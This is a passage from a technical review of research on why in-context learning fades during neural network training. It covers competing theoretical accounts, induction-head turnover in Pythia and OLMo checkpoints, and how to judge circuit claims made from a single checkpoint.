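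The measurements largely agree. The difference in loss between the two formulas shrank as the number of tasks grew. The estimated LLC of the networks that ended up memorising rose with the number of tasks, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest these networks may have memorised their tasks incompletely.

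The estimates come from networks at the end of training. For example, the LLC of ridge regression was estimated in networks trained on so many tasks that they never moved away from ridge regression, rather than in networks that implement it only temporarily. No one has shown how to convert Bayesian samples into training steps, either.

The crossover equation also predicts that every network will eventually memorise, because n grows faster than ln n. But Carroll and colleagues saw no departure from ridge regression with 362 or more tasks. They list four possible reasons without choosing between them: the networks may lack capacity, they may not have trained for long enough, they may become less able to change during training, or training may really differ from Bayesian inference.

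### A rational choice between two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar tradeoff to three tasks: regression, a classification task based on Nguyen and Reddy's, and drawing balls from urns. It uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data given limited computational resources.

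To see how the two predictors differ, suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and the prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.89 on the next draw. The generalising predictor starts with equal probability on every mixture of colours. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts, so it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

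The framework treats a network's behaviour as a weighted average of these two predictors. The weighting depends on how well each predictor explains the data and how complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favours simpler solutions and that loss falls as a power of the amount of data. Without examining the transformers' weights, they fitted three free parameters and could then predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for the fit.

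In all three settings, increasing the number of training tasks moved networks from the memorising predictor to the generalising one, but longer training at an intermediate number of tasks moved them back to memorising. The framework also predicted that the time until ICL fades would grow more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

Accurately predicting a network's outputs provides little evidence of how it produces them, because a gradual shift in a weighted average could come from two circuits or from one circuit that changes. Transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, provide better evidence. Park and colleagues (2024) identified four phases in these transformers. A network can memorise the training chains or generalise to new ones, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs.

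Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced these phases with a two-layer transformer and chains of ten states. They then removed connections between components one at a time to find the circuit behind each phase. Every network first used the frequencies of single states, and the phases that followed depended on the number of chains.

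| Training chains | Development after the first phase |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorising |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalising with pairs, then memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalising with pairs, with no later fading expected |

When a network generalised with pairs, its second layer contained an induction head. When it memorised with pairs, the second layer instead averaged information about all the pairs in the prompt, and its MLP used this average to recognise the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one computed from another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

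The circuits were distinct, but their first layers were similar because both attended to the previous state. In the character task, the second layer stayed the same while the first changed. Which part of an ICL circuit remains after the ability fades therefore depends on the task.

Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 7,000 from training times. They measured the time from when a network started generalising with pairs until its training loss fell below what generalising alone can achieve. For K chains, this time grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so ICL should last 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. The share of chains that the networks had memorised gave an estimate consistent with 7,000. The team suggests that above this number the network can't reliably encode and retrieve individual chains. Capacity would then explain why some networks keep ICL, even if learning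 speeds determine which ones acquire it.

### Generalising as underfitting

Turnbull and Simon argue that fading does not require a separate ICL circuit. In their account, the generalising solution in regression is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one, so a network passes through it on the way to memorising.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with training tasks +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. The memorising solution then simplifies to

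f_mem = tanh(s) · x_q, where s = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / σ²

In the example, x = 1, y = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25 give s = 2. As before, tanh 2 is 0.96. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at +1 and −1. Near zero, tanh s equals s − s³/3 plus smaller terms.

A model that has learned only a straight-line approximation to this curve predicts a slope proportional to Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ. Like ridge regression, it gives an intermediate slope when the examples suggest one. Learning the bend in the curve pulls the prediction towards one of the two training tasks. The straight-line term multiplies three quantities from the prompt (xᵢ, yᵢ and x_q), so it has degree 3. The next term, s³ · x_q, has degree 7.

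For the general case, Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel regression. The kernels they studied learn low-degree terms first:

1. The term of degree 1 predicts the average of the training tasks.
2. The main term of degree 3 estimates the task from the examples in the prompt and comes close to ridge regression.
3. Higher terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the prediction towards the nearest one.

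These statistics are the tasks' cumulants. The first two are the mean and the covariance. The third measures skew, and the fourth, also called kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero. A finite set of tasks drawn from one has nonzero higher cumulants by chance, and these shrink as the number of tasks grows. This explains why more tasks favour generalising, without reference to circuits or capacity.

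Turnbull and Simon's kernel experiments used at most about 50,000 prompts. Kernel regression needs so much data that these experiments covered only the approach to ridge regression. The theory predicted that the error would later rise. To observe this rise, they trained random-feature networks, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output layer. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million prompts, as the networks learned the degree-3 term. It rose after about 10 million prompts, as the networks learned higher-degree terms.

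In another run, Turnbull and Simon used four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The tasks (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) meet these conditions. The network came close to perfect predictions on new tasks after learning the degree-3 term, and it showed no sign of memorising after about 800 million prompts, though they expect it to memorise eventually. This was a single run with unusually long prompts of 96 examples, but it shows that a model can generalise from very few tasks if they are spread evenly enough.

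The theory covers models with fixed features, so it was also tested on 12-layer transformers, which learn features. Each was trained for 300,000 steps on a set of 256 eight-dimensional tasks, and all the sets had exactly the same mean and covariance.

| Set of 256 tasks | Size of the fourth cumulant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approached ridge regression, then memorised |
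| Fourth cumulant cut to 30% of its starting value | 2.4 | Memorised later |
| Fourth cumulant removed | At most 0.002 | Kept generalising to the end of the run |

The random draws differ from the other two sets of tasks in more than the fourth cumulant. To build those two sets, Turnbull and Simon paired every task with its opposite, which removes all skew, and also reduced the sixth cumulant. The comparison between the set with a reduced fourth cumulant and the set with it removed is therefore cleaner. The later memorising in that comparison supports the claim that transformers memorise through the statistics the theory identifies.

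The account applies more narrowly than its conclusion about ICL suggests. The derivation assumes linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon don't claim to have shown the same for other tasks. In the character task, it isn't clear how copying a label from the prompt could be a low-degree version of recalling the stored label. Singh and colleagues also swapped weights to trace the change in that task to particular layers, which a theory of polynomial terms doesn't explain.

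### Where the accounts disagree

All five accounts can explain why ICL comes first, and all of them predict that it lasts longer when the training data contain more classes or tasks. Another experiment that varies only this number would therefore do little to decide between them. They differ more on the following points:

| Account | Does it need distinct circuits? | Must memorising be more complex? | Data change that should preserve ICL |
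|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speeds | Yes | No, only slower to learn | More items, so that memorising takes longer |
| Lower error | It assumes two predictors | No | Making copying as accurate as recall |
| Loss against complexity | No | Yes, if ICL is to fade | More tasks, so that the loss gap shrinks |
| Rational choice | No, only two patterns of behaviour | Yes | More tasks |
| Underfitting | No | Yes, in polynomial degree | Tasks whose statistics are closer to normal |

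Because fixed-feature models also generalise and then memorise, fading in regression doesn't require two competing circuits. But transformers may still form them, as they did when Gibson and colleagues trained them on Markov chains. To test whether the change is confined to one part of the network, researchers could swap single layers between an early and a late checkpoint of a regression transformer, as Singh and colleagues did in the character task. If the memorising solution develops from the generalising one through small changes throughout the network, swapping any single layer should not restore the generalising solution.

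Turnbull and Simon trained transformers without weight decay, and those trained on random draws still moved from ridge regression to memorising. A penalty on attention therefore can't be the general cause of fading, but it could still be the cause where copying and recall are equally accurate, as in Nguyen and Reddy's task.

Learning speeds matter in other ways, though. Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head by shrinking one gradient, which left the network's possible solutions, their losses and their complexity unchanged. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, the number rose about tenfold. The first result is hard to explain if only loss and complexity determine what a network learns. However, both experiments concern whether ICL forms. Slowing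 only the memorising circuit after ICL has peaked would test whether speed also determines when ICL fades.

The altered sets of 256 tasks are a problem for explanations based on complexity. In the symmetric sets, half of the tasks determine the other half, so the memorising solution should if anything be simpler than with random draws. Turnbull and Simon also found that its error differed only slightly between the sets. If complexity depends mainly on the number of tasks to store, networks should have memorised the symmetric sets at least as early as random ones, but they did so later or not at all. The LLC might still be higher for the symmetric sets, since it depends on the network and not on the length of the task list. Estimating it for each set would show whether the loss-complexity account is consistent with the result.

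The two accounts also lead to opposite predictions for very small sets of tasks. In the runs by Carroll and colleagues, transformers trained on up to four tasks memorised them without first moving towards ridge regression. They attribute this to the low complexity of storing so few tasks. According to the underfitting account, the arrangement of the tasks matters more than their number. Training the same transformer once on four evenly spread tasks in three dimensions and once on four unevenly spread ones would distinguish between the accounts. If it temporarily moved towards ridge regression only on the even set, that would favour underfitting.

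For the character task, the most informative results so far come from experiments that made the matching drawing identical to the query. They favour accounts in which a small difference in accuracy decides whether ICL lasts, namely the lower-error account and the one by Singh and colleagues. An experiment could distinguish between these two by making ICL exactly as accurate as recall while stopping the strategies from sharing a second layer. ICL should still form and persist if accuracy alone matters, but it should form much later or not at all if it depends on parts that CIWL has already built.

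## Checking the results in language-model pretraining

Most of the evidence on why in-context learning (ICL) fades comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Repeating those experiments on large language models would mean training many of them, which is too expensive for most researchers. They instead analyse training runs whose developers published checkpoints. The most widely used checkpoints come from EleutherAI's Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Every Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, 11 from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The OLMo and OLMoE models from the Allen Institute for AI have fewer early checkpoints, but the models with about a billion active parameters trained on 10 to 17 times as many tokens as Pythia.

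An in-context learning ability, the algorithm behind it and the heads that carry out the algorithm can each change while the others stay the same. In the character task, a two-layer network stopped learning from the prompt while its second-layer heads went on matching and copying. A language model might instead keep an ability while different heads start to carry out the algorithm, which is called turnover. Someone who tracks only the original heads could mistake turnover for fading.

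### An algorithm that outlasts its heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They examined indirect object identification most closely. In this task, a model given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom handed the ball to" should continue with "Anna". The model has to take the name from the prompt, but it doesn't learn a new task from examples.

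At the end of training, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model works in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier copy of it.
2. Other heads pass this information on and steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

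The heads in these roles changed during training. One head was working as a name mover by about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In another task, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost that function near the end of training, just as a different head gained it. Once a model had learned the four tasks, its performance on them generally did not decline. The only marked decline was in the smallest model, on matching verbs to their subjects.

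Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much each step depended on the expected heads. They disrupted those heads and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disrupting every component that could have influenced that step. Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The shares didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

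With a share of 50%, other mechanisms could also contribute to the answer, and their importance could have changed. The team also worked out the algorithm from the final checkpoint and then looked for it in earlier ones, so a different early algorithm might show up only as a lower share. They traced the algorithm over training for only this task, in one family of models.

The task is a weak test of competition between ICL and in-weights learning (IWL), because the names differ from prompt to prompt, so the model can't store the answer in its weights. ICL could last on this task and still fade on tasks that the model could also solve with IWL.

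The team also compared the full lists of components in each circuit. The lists fluctuated, especially in the smaller models, but became more similar to the final list as training went on. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" after a name still changed considerably late in training.

### Turnover among induction heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines turnover among induction heads in three models. This single-author preprint covers one training run per model and uses artificial sequences, so its results need replication.

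| Model | Attention heads | Training tokens | Earliest checkpoint available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3.0 trillion | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion tokens |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its multi-layer perceptrons. It uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu says the study covers ten checkpoints per model, but mentions only eight for OLMoE in the limitations section.

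At each checkpoint, Xu ran 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained random filler, a pair of tokens A B, more filler and a second A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by a baseline for its attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. If the baseline is the average over about 250 other positions, a head needs to put roughly a sixth of its attention on B to reach that threshold.

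Xu screened every head at every checkpoint. Tracing back only the induction heads found at the final checkpoint would miss any that were strong early in training but later faded.

Induction heads formed early in all three models. At least three heads passed the screen by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2% of training), 23 billion in OLMo (0.8%) and 20 billion in OLMoE (0.4%). OLMoE's heads may have formed much sooner, because that is its earliest public checkpoint. The timing in Pythia is compatible with the early phase change that Olsson and colleagues reported.

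Another measure, the participation ratio, rose before selectivity did. It estimates how many independent directions a head's output varies in. For the Pythia head that was the strongest induction head at the end of training, it rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. The head's selectivity was only 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens, then reached 172 at 6.3 billion. Heads that specialise in other functions also have high participation ratios, so a rise doesn't identify a future induction head.

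### How much the circuits overlap

To measure turnover, Xu compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end:

overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set

The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Xu doesn't list the counts behind these values, but other figures in the paper imply the following:

| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | In both | In either | Overlap |
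|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The final circuits have only three or four heads, so a single head changes the overlap a lot. One of Pythia's strongest early heads ended close to the threshold. If it had counted as a final induction head, the overlap would have been 3/6, or 0.50. Xu reports overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

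OLMo's overlap is 0.33 because its early head remained and two others joined it. The value also depends on which checkpoint counts as the moment of formation. Xu places formation at about 10 billion tokens, but a table in the paper shows that two of the three final heads had already qualified by then, which would make the overlap 0.67. The reported 0.33 fits the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens, where the table shows that only one of them had qualified.

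An overlap of a third is also far more than chance would produce. Random sets of five and three heads drawn from Pythia's 128 would share 0.12 heads on average, whereas the actual sets share two.

The changes in individual heads are stronger evidence of turnover than the overlap, because they are too large to depend on the exact threshold. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end, while another of its heads rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia, a head that had not passed the threshold at formation finished at 113.

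Xu also applied the screen to attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink after becoming one. The screen therefore doesn't produce turnover in every kind of head.

### Whether former induction heads still matter

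A head that no longer attends to B may still help the model predict it. Xu tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero and measuring how often the model's top prediction was B.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy at formation (percentage points) | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three heads that stopped passing | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia, final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
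| OLMoE, heads that stopped passing | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Pythia's three former induction heads had become attention sinks. Removing them at the end of training had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers, so the model no longer used them for this task.

In OLMoE, one former induction head became a sink, and removing it alone lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The two strongest induction heads became duplicate-token heads. In the sequence A B C D A, a duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first A instead of to B. Removing one of these two heads still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, although its selectivity for B had fallen from 156 to 1.

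Xu proposes that the head moved to another step of the same circuit. A duplicate-token head finds the earlier A, and a later head can use that location to find the token that followed A. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs of a circuit like this in GPT-2. Another OLMoE head supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never passed the induction screen, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. But the ablations don't show where a head's output goes, so they can't confirm that later induction heads use it.

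The induction screen can therefore make turnover look more complete than it is. Two of the heads that disappeared from OLMoE's list had changed their attention pattern, but at least one still contributed to induction. Xu attributes the difference between the models to what their heads became, not to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. But OLMoE was the only model in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads, so other explanations are possible.

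The accuracy figures cast doubt on Xu's other conclusion, that the ability remains stable while its implementation changes. At the end of training, accuracy was about 4–5%. When the ability formed, removing three heads from Pythia lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so it must have been at least 10.2% before the removal. By this measure, Pythia's accuracy fell by at least half, and OLMoE's figures imply a similar decline.

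That doesn't necessarily mean the models lost the ability to copy. In Xu's sequences, only one pair is set up to repeat amid random filler, so there is little evidence that B will come next. When Şahin and colleagues instead repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens, their ordinary model usually continued it correctly. Xu's models may have become less likely to copy after a single match while remaining able to copy longer repeats. Testing both kinds of sequence at the same checkpoints would show whether this happened.

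### Induction heads that change function

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads, which encode the task, across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. To score a function-vector head, they gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, which made the task hard to identify. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

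Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened until the end of training. Meanwhile, induction scores levelled off or declined slightly.

Many of the heads that ended training with the highest function-vector scores started out with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. The heads with the highest final induction scores had low function-vector scores throughout training.

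Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the fall in some heads' induction scores. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop function vectors, which then replace it. Or a head may combine induction with other functions, which makes its attention patterns more varied and lowers its induction score. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. But the first explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

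Şahin and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. When they trained models without a reward for copying, function-vector heads still formed and remained important for tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. So function vectors don't seem to require a large set of strong induction heads, though those models still did some prefix matching.

Some induction heads may develop into heads that copy whole words. Feucht and colleagues scored heads for this at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", they inserted a head's output just before the word and measured whether "p" became more likely one step later. A head that raises this probability probably carries information about the whole word, since a head that copies single tokens would promote "window" instead.

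In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest "concept heads" had earlier scored high for copying single tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The plots cover only the four strongest heads of each kind in each model, so they don't show how common this change is.

Concept heads and function-vector heads have different functions, even though their scores are weakly correlated. Feucht and colleagues showed this in Llama-2-7b by transferring head outputs between translation prompts. Transferring the outputs of concept heads changed which word the model translated but not the language of its answer, while transferring those of function-vector heads changed only the language. If the checkpoint results hold more widely, heads that start by copying tokens can take on quite different functions later.

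These results also limit what Xu's ablations can show. Xu's categories don't include function-vector or concept heads, and such heads do little on random tokens. A head that looks like an attention sink on those sequences could still be active on a prompt with worked examples. Xu calls Pythia's three former induction heads inert, but this applies only to copying random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt studied the same model, so comparing the two sets of heads would be a simple way to check whether any of the three had become function-vector heads.

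### Looking for fading in language models

Researchers have to test in-context learning itself over training to find out whether it fades, because changes in the attention heads aren't enough to show this. In the Pythia models studied by Yin and Steinhardt, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Kapl and colleagues also saw few-shot performance improve in models with up to 3 billion parameters. These results are evidence against a general loss of in-context learning in those runs.

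The runs could still be too short to show fading. Singh and colleagues found fading in the character task only by training far past where earlier researchers had stopped. Şahin and colleagues use an estimate that the most efficient amount of training for a model with 1 billion parameters is about 20 billion tokens. Pythia 1B trained on about 15 times that amount and OLMo 1B on about 150 times. OLMo still had three induction heads at the end, so even heavy overtraining didn't eliminate the attention pattern. But Xu didn't measure few-shot learning, so the result doesn't show whether OLMo became better or worse at it.

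Few-shot accuracy can also rise while a model shifts towards IWL. Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with Egypt. The examples show what kind of answer is needed, but "Cairo" has to come from the model's weights. Accuracy may therefore rise because the model has learned more capitals during training, even if it has become worse at learning from the examples. The Flip evaluator avoids this problem in the character task by using labels that contradict the trained ones. A similar test for a language model would include examples that contradict what it learned in training, and researchers would repeat the test at every checkpoint.

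Bryan Chan and colleagues ran a test of this kind by fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where someone lives. Four used real names and cities, and four used invented ones. The model learned all the real pairs and about half of the invented ones. They then gave it prompts that named a different city before asking the question. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the one it had memorised. Even when it followed the prompt, the memorised city was more probable than before fine-tuning.

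But the researchers deliberately trained the model on a handful of facts and tested it on those same facts. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining has this effect, or that the model became worse at using prompts about other people.

The most direct evidence of fading on natural text comes from Anand and colleagues in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and tested whether a simple classifier could read a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. A model can store a familiar word's part of speech in its weights or infer it from the sentence, as when "the blick is very old" shows that "blick" is a noun.

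Structural ICL has to work for arbitrary tokens, including ones the model has never seen. Conditional ICL can draw on what the model has learned about familiar tokens. Structural ICL fell to chance after fairly few training steps. Conditional ICL also declined, but over a much longer period.

The result shows that a model's use of context can decline as it trains on ordinary language. But it applies to a narrower skill than few-shot learning and to a different type of model from GPT or Pythia. The test itself may also cause part of the measured fall in structural ICL. During training, the vectors for familiar words change while those for unseen tokens receive little or no useful training, so unseen tokens may become increasingly unlike anything the model normally processes.

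None of these studies shows a next-token language model losing its general ability to learn from examples during ordinary pretraining. They don't rule out such a loss in longer runs, or on particular tasks, where an average over many tasks could hide it.

### Why text may preserve in-context learning

In the character task, a network that had stored every label in its weights no longer needed the prompt. A language model trained on text has fewer opportunities to drop either strategy completely.

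At the beginning of a document, there is little or nothing to copy, so a model has to rely on what it has stored in its weights. By itself, this would favour IWL, but it also means that the two strategies are often useful for different predictions. Bryan Chan and colleagues theorise that models recall common items and use the context for rare ones. Text contains both kinds of item throughout training.

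New documents also keep introducing new combinations, such as the names of people in a story or variables in a program. If a story introduces a doctor called Marta Quill, a model that has never seen the name can complete its second mention only by using the first. Training therefore continues to reward ICL, however many older names the model has memorised. In the experiment by Kapl and colleagues, ICL declined even on new characters, but those characters appeared only in the tests, so training never rewarded the networks for handling unfamiliar ones.

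Repetition in text is also often exact, and exact matches were enough to make ICL persist in the two-layer network on the character task.

These differences make a complete loss of ICL less likely, but they don't guarantee that it lasts. If developers run out of new text and train repeatedly on the same documents, names that were once new become familiar, and the data become more like the character task. Fading could also affect only common items. In synthetic experiments by Bryan Chan and colleagues, transformers stopped using the prompt sooner for frequent classes than for rare ones, so for a while they used memory for the frequent classes and the prompt for the rare ones. A language model might similarly start to ignore a prompt that contradicts a well-known fact while still following one about an obscure person. An average over both kinds of prompt could stay flat or rise, so a test for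 fading should report results separately by how often each item occurred in the training data.

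## Judging a mechanistic claim made from one checkpoint

Developers usually publish only the final checkpoint of a language model, so most claims about circuits come from a single copy of the weights. Tests on that copy can settle some of these claims, but not those about earlier training, further training or other models.

| Claim | What one checkpoint supports | Further evidence needed | Likely error without it |
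|---|---|---|---|
| This component is needed for this behaviour now | The claim itself, for the inputs tested | None from training | None about training, but a few prompts may not represent the behaviour |
| The circuit will persist | The circuit exists at this point | Later checkpoints or continued training | Relying on a head that later changes function |
| Its formation caused the ability | The ability depends on it now | Earlier checkpoints and an intervention during training | Inventing a purpose for a leftover, or crediting one of several parts |
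| Models of this kind use this mechanism | One model uses it | Other seeds, sizes and training data | Treating an accident of one run as a rule |
| The model lacks this mechanism | One test did not find it | Other tests, a model known to have it, earlier and later checkpoints | Mistaking a redundant or temporary mechanism for an absent one |

### What a component does now

Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific. Necessity is the share of performance that the model loses when researchers ablate the component:

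necessity = 1 − (performance without the component) / (performance of the full model)

Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else:

sufficiency = (performance with only the component) / (performance of the full model)

Removing a component may damage the whole model, so researchers test specificity by comparing the effect on the behaviour being studied with the effect on other behaviours. They should also compare the results with those from removing an equal number of random components of the same size.

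Necessity and sufficiency can differ greatly. In the clamping study, Head 3 could solve the character task almost alone, but the other heads could also solve it without Head 3. Within its layer, Head 3 has a sufficiency of about 0.98 and a necessity of about 0.02. Chance accuracy also affects the scores. If accuracy on a two-choice task falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance, the ability has gone but necessity is only 0.5.

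The result may also depend on the inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun measured how much ablating each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections changed its performance, ranked the connections by this effect, and compared the rankings across combinations. The combinations fell into about five groups, such as those with numbers of equal length and those with a longer first number. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

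With a looser similarity cutoff, all 64 combinations formed a single group, so their circuits probably share some components. But a circuit found with three-digit sums may not fully explain how the same model adds a two-digit number to a five-digit one. Researchers who make a claim about a single checkpoint therefore have to state which inputs they tested.

### Whether the circuit will last

A claim that a circuit will last should specify whether the ability, the algorithm or the particular heads will last, because one can persist while another changes. In the character task, second-layer heads kept matching and copying after the network had switched strategies. In language models, some induction heads stopped doing induction and others took over.

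If a developer plans to train a model further, the later checkpoints don't exist yet, but forked runs can provide some evidence about them. Researchers start several runs from the same checkpoint, change one factor, such as data order, and compare the results. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues forked runs from different points in training. Forks from early checkpoints could end in separate regions of low loss, while forks from later checkpoints tended to end in solutions with no rise in loss along the straight line between their weights.

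A rise in loss between two solutions suggests that their mechanisms differ, but the mechanisms may differ even without a rise. Researchers therefore still have to test the circuit in each fork. If all the forks use the same kind of data, researchers also can't tell whether the circuit would survive fine-tuning on a different kind.

A measuring tool can also fail while the mechanism is still there. Two checkpoints may represent the same property along different directions in their internal vectors, so a classifier trained to detect it at one checkpoint can fail at another. Researchers therefore have to refit such tools at each checkpoint before concluding that the property has disappeared.

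### Changes that come from the method

The same two models can look similar or different depending on how researchers select and compare their components. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights held at zero during training. They ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through each head.

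Sheng and Fu then calculated the overlap between the models' top ten heads in the same way as Xu. The average was 0.666, about the overlap between two lists that share eight of their ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which tended to put the same heads in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly half a shared head on average.

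A separate analysis that had no ties gave an overlap of about 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance, which suggests that the high overlap came from the tie-breaking rule. The experiment compared models with different training constraints, not two checkpoints from one run, but ties can also distort measurements of turnover. If 20 heads tie for ten places, two random selections from the same scores will share five heads on average, for an overlap of about 5/15, or 0.33. Xu reported about the same overlap as evidence of turnover, but used a threshold, which doesn't require breaking ties.

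Repeating an analysis on a single model can also give a different circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a prompt such as A B C D … A B C should be followed by D. They used an automatic method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter most to the output. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three per model for each of five token sets. Four sets contained tokens from different frequency ranges, and the fifth was a control.

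The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. However, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with tokens from other ranges. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions using tokens from the same range also produced different circuits that did the same computation.

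Circuits extracted from two checkpoints can differ even if the mechanism has not changed. To check for this, a researcher can extract the circuit several times at each checkpoint and keep the connections that appear in most extractions. The difference between checkpoints should be clearly larger than the difference between repeated extractions at the same checkpoint. The researcher should also test each circuit on the inputs used to extract the other.

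A test of a circuit should keep only the connections in that circuit. If researchers keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, the test includes parts of the model outside the circuit. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Why the mechanism formed

The subtitle of *Position*, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, comes from the film industry's phrase for leaving a mistake during shooting and correcting it in editing. The paper argues that AI developers do something similar when they train an unwanted behaviour out of a finished model without asking why it arose. In its view, a science of AI should instead let them predict a model's properties from its training setup, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

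The paper's example is selective neurons, which activate for one output class. They looked like a promising way to understand a network because each seemed to have a clear meaning. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that these neurons harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that they were a remnant of early training.

In this example, evidence that selective neurons harmed performance was enough to reject the idea that good performance depended on them. Explaining why the network had these neurons required their training history. The example therefore shows that some interpretations need a training history, but not that all do.

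Earlier checkpoints can show whether a mechanism formed before an ability, but the timing could be a coincidence. Researchers therefore need to change when the mechanism forms, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys. *Position* also describes an experiment by Angelica Chen and colleagues on models that fill in missing words. Attention linking grammatically related words appeared suddenly in these models, just before their grammatical ability improved. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern during training, the improvement came later.

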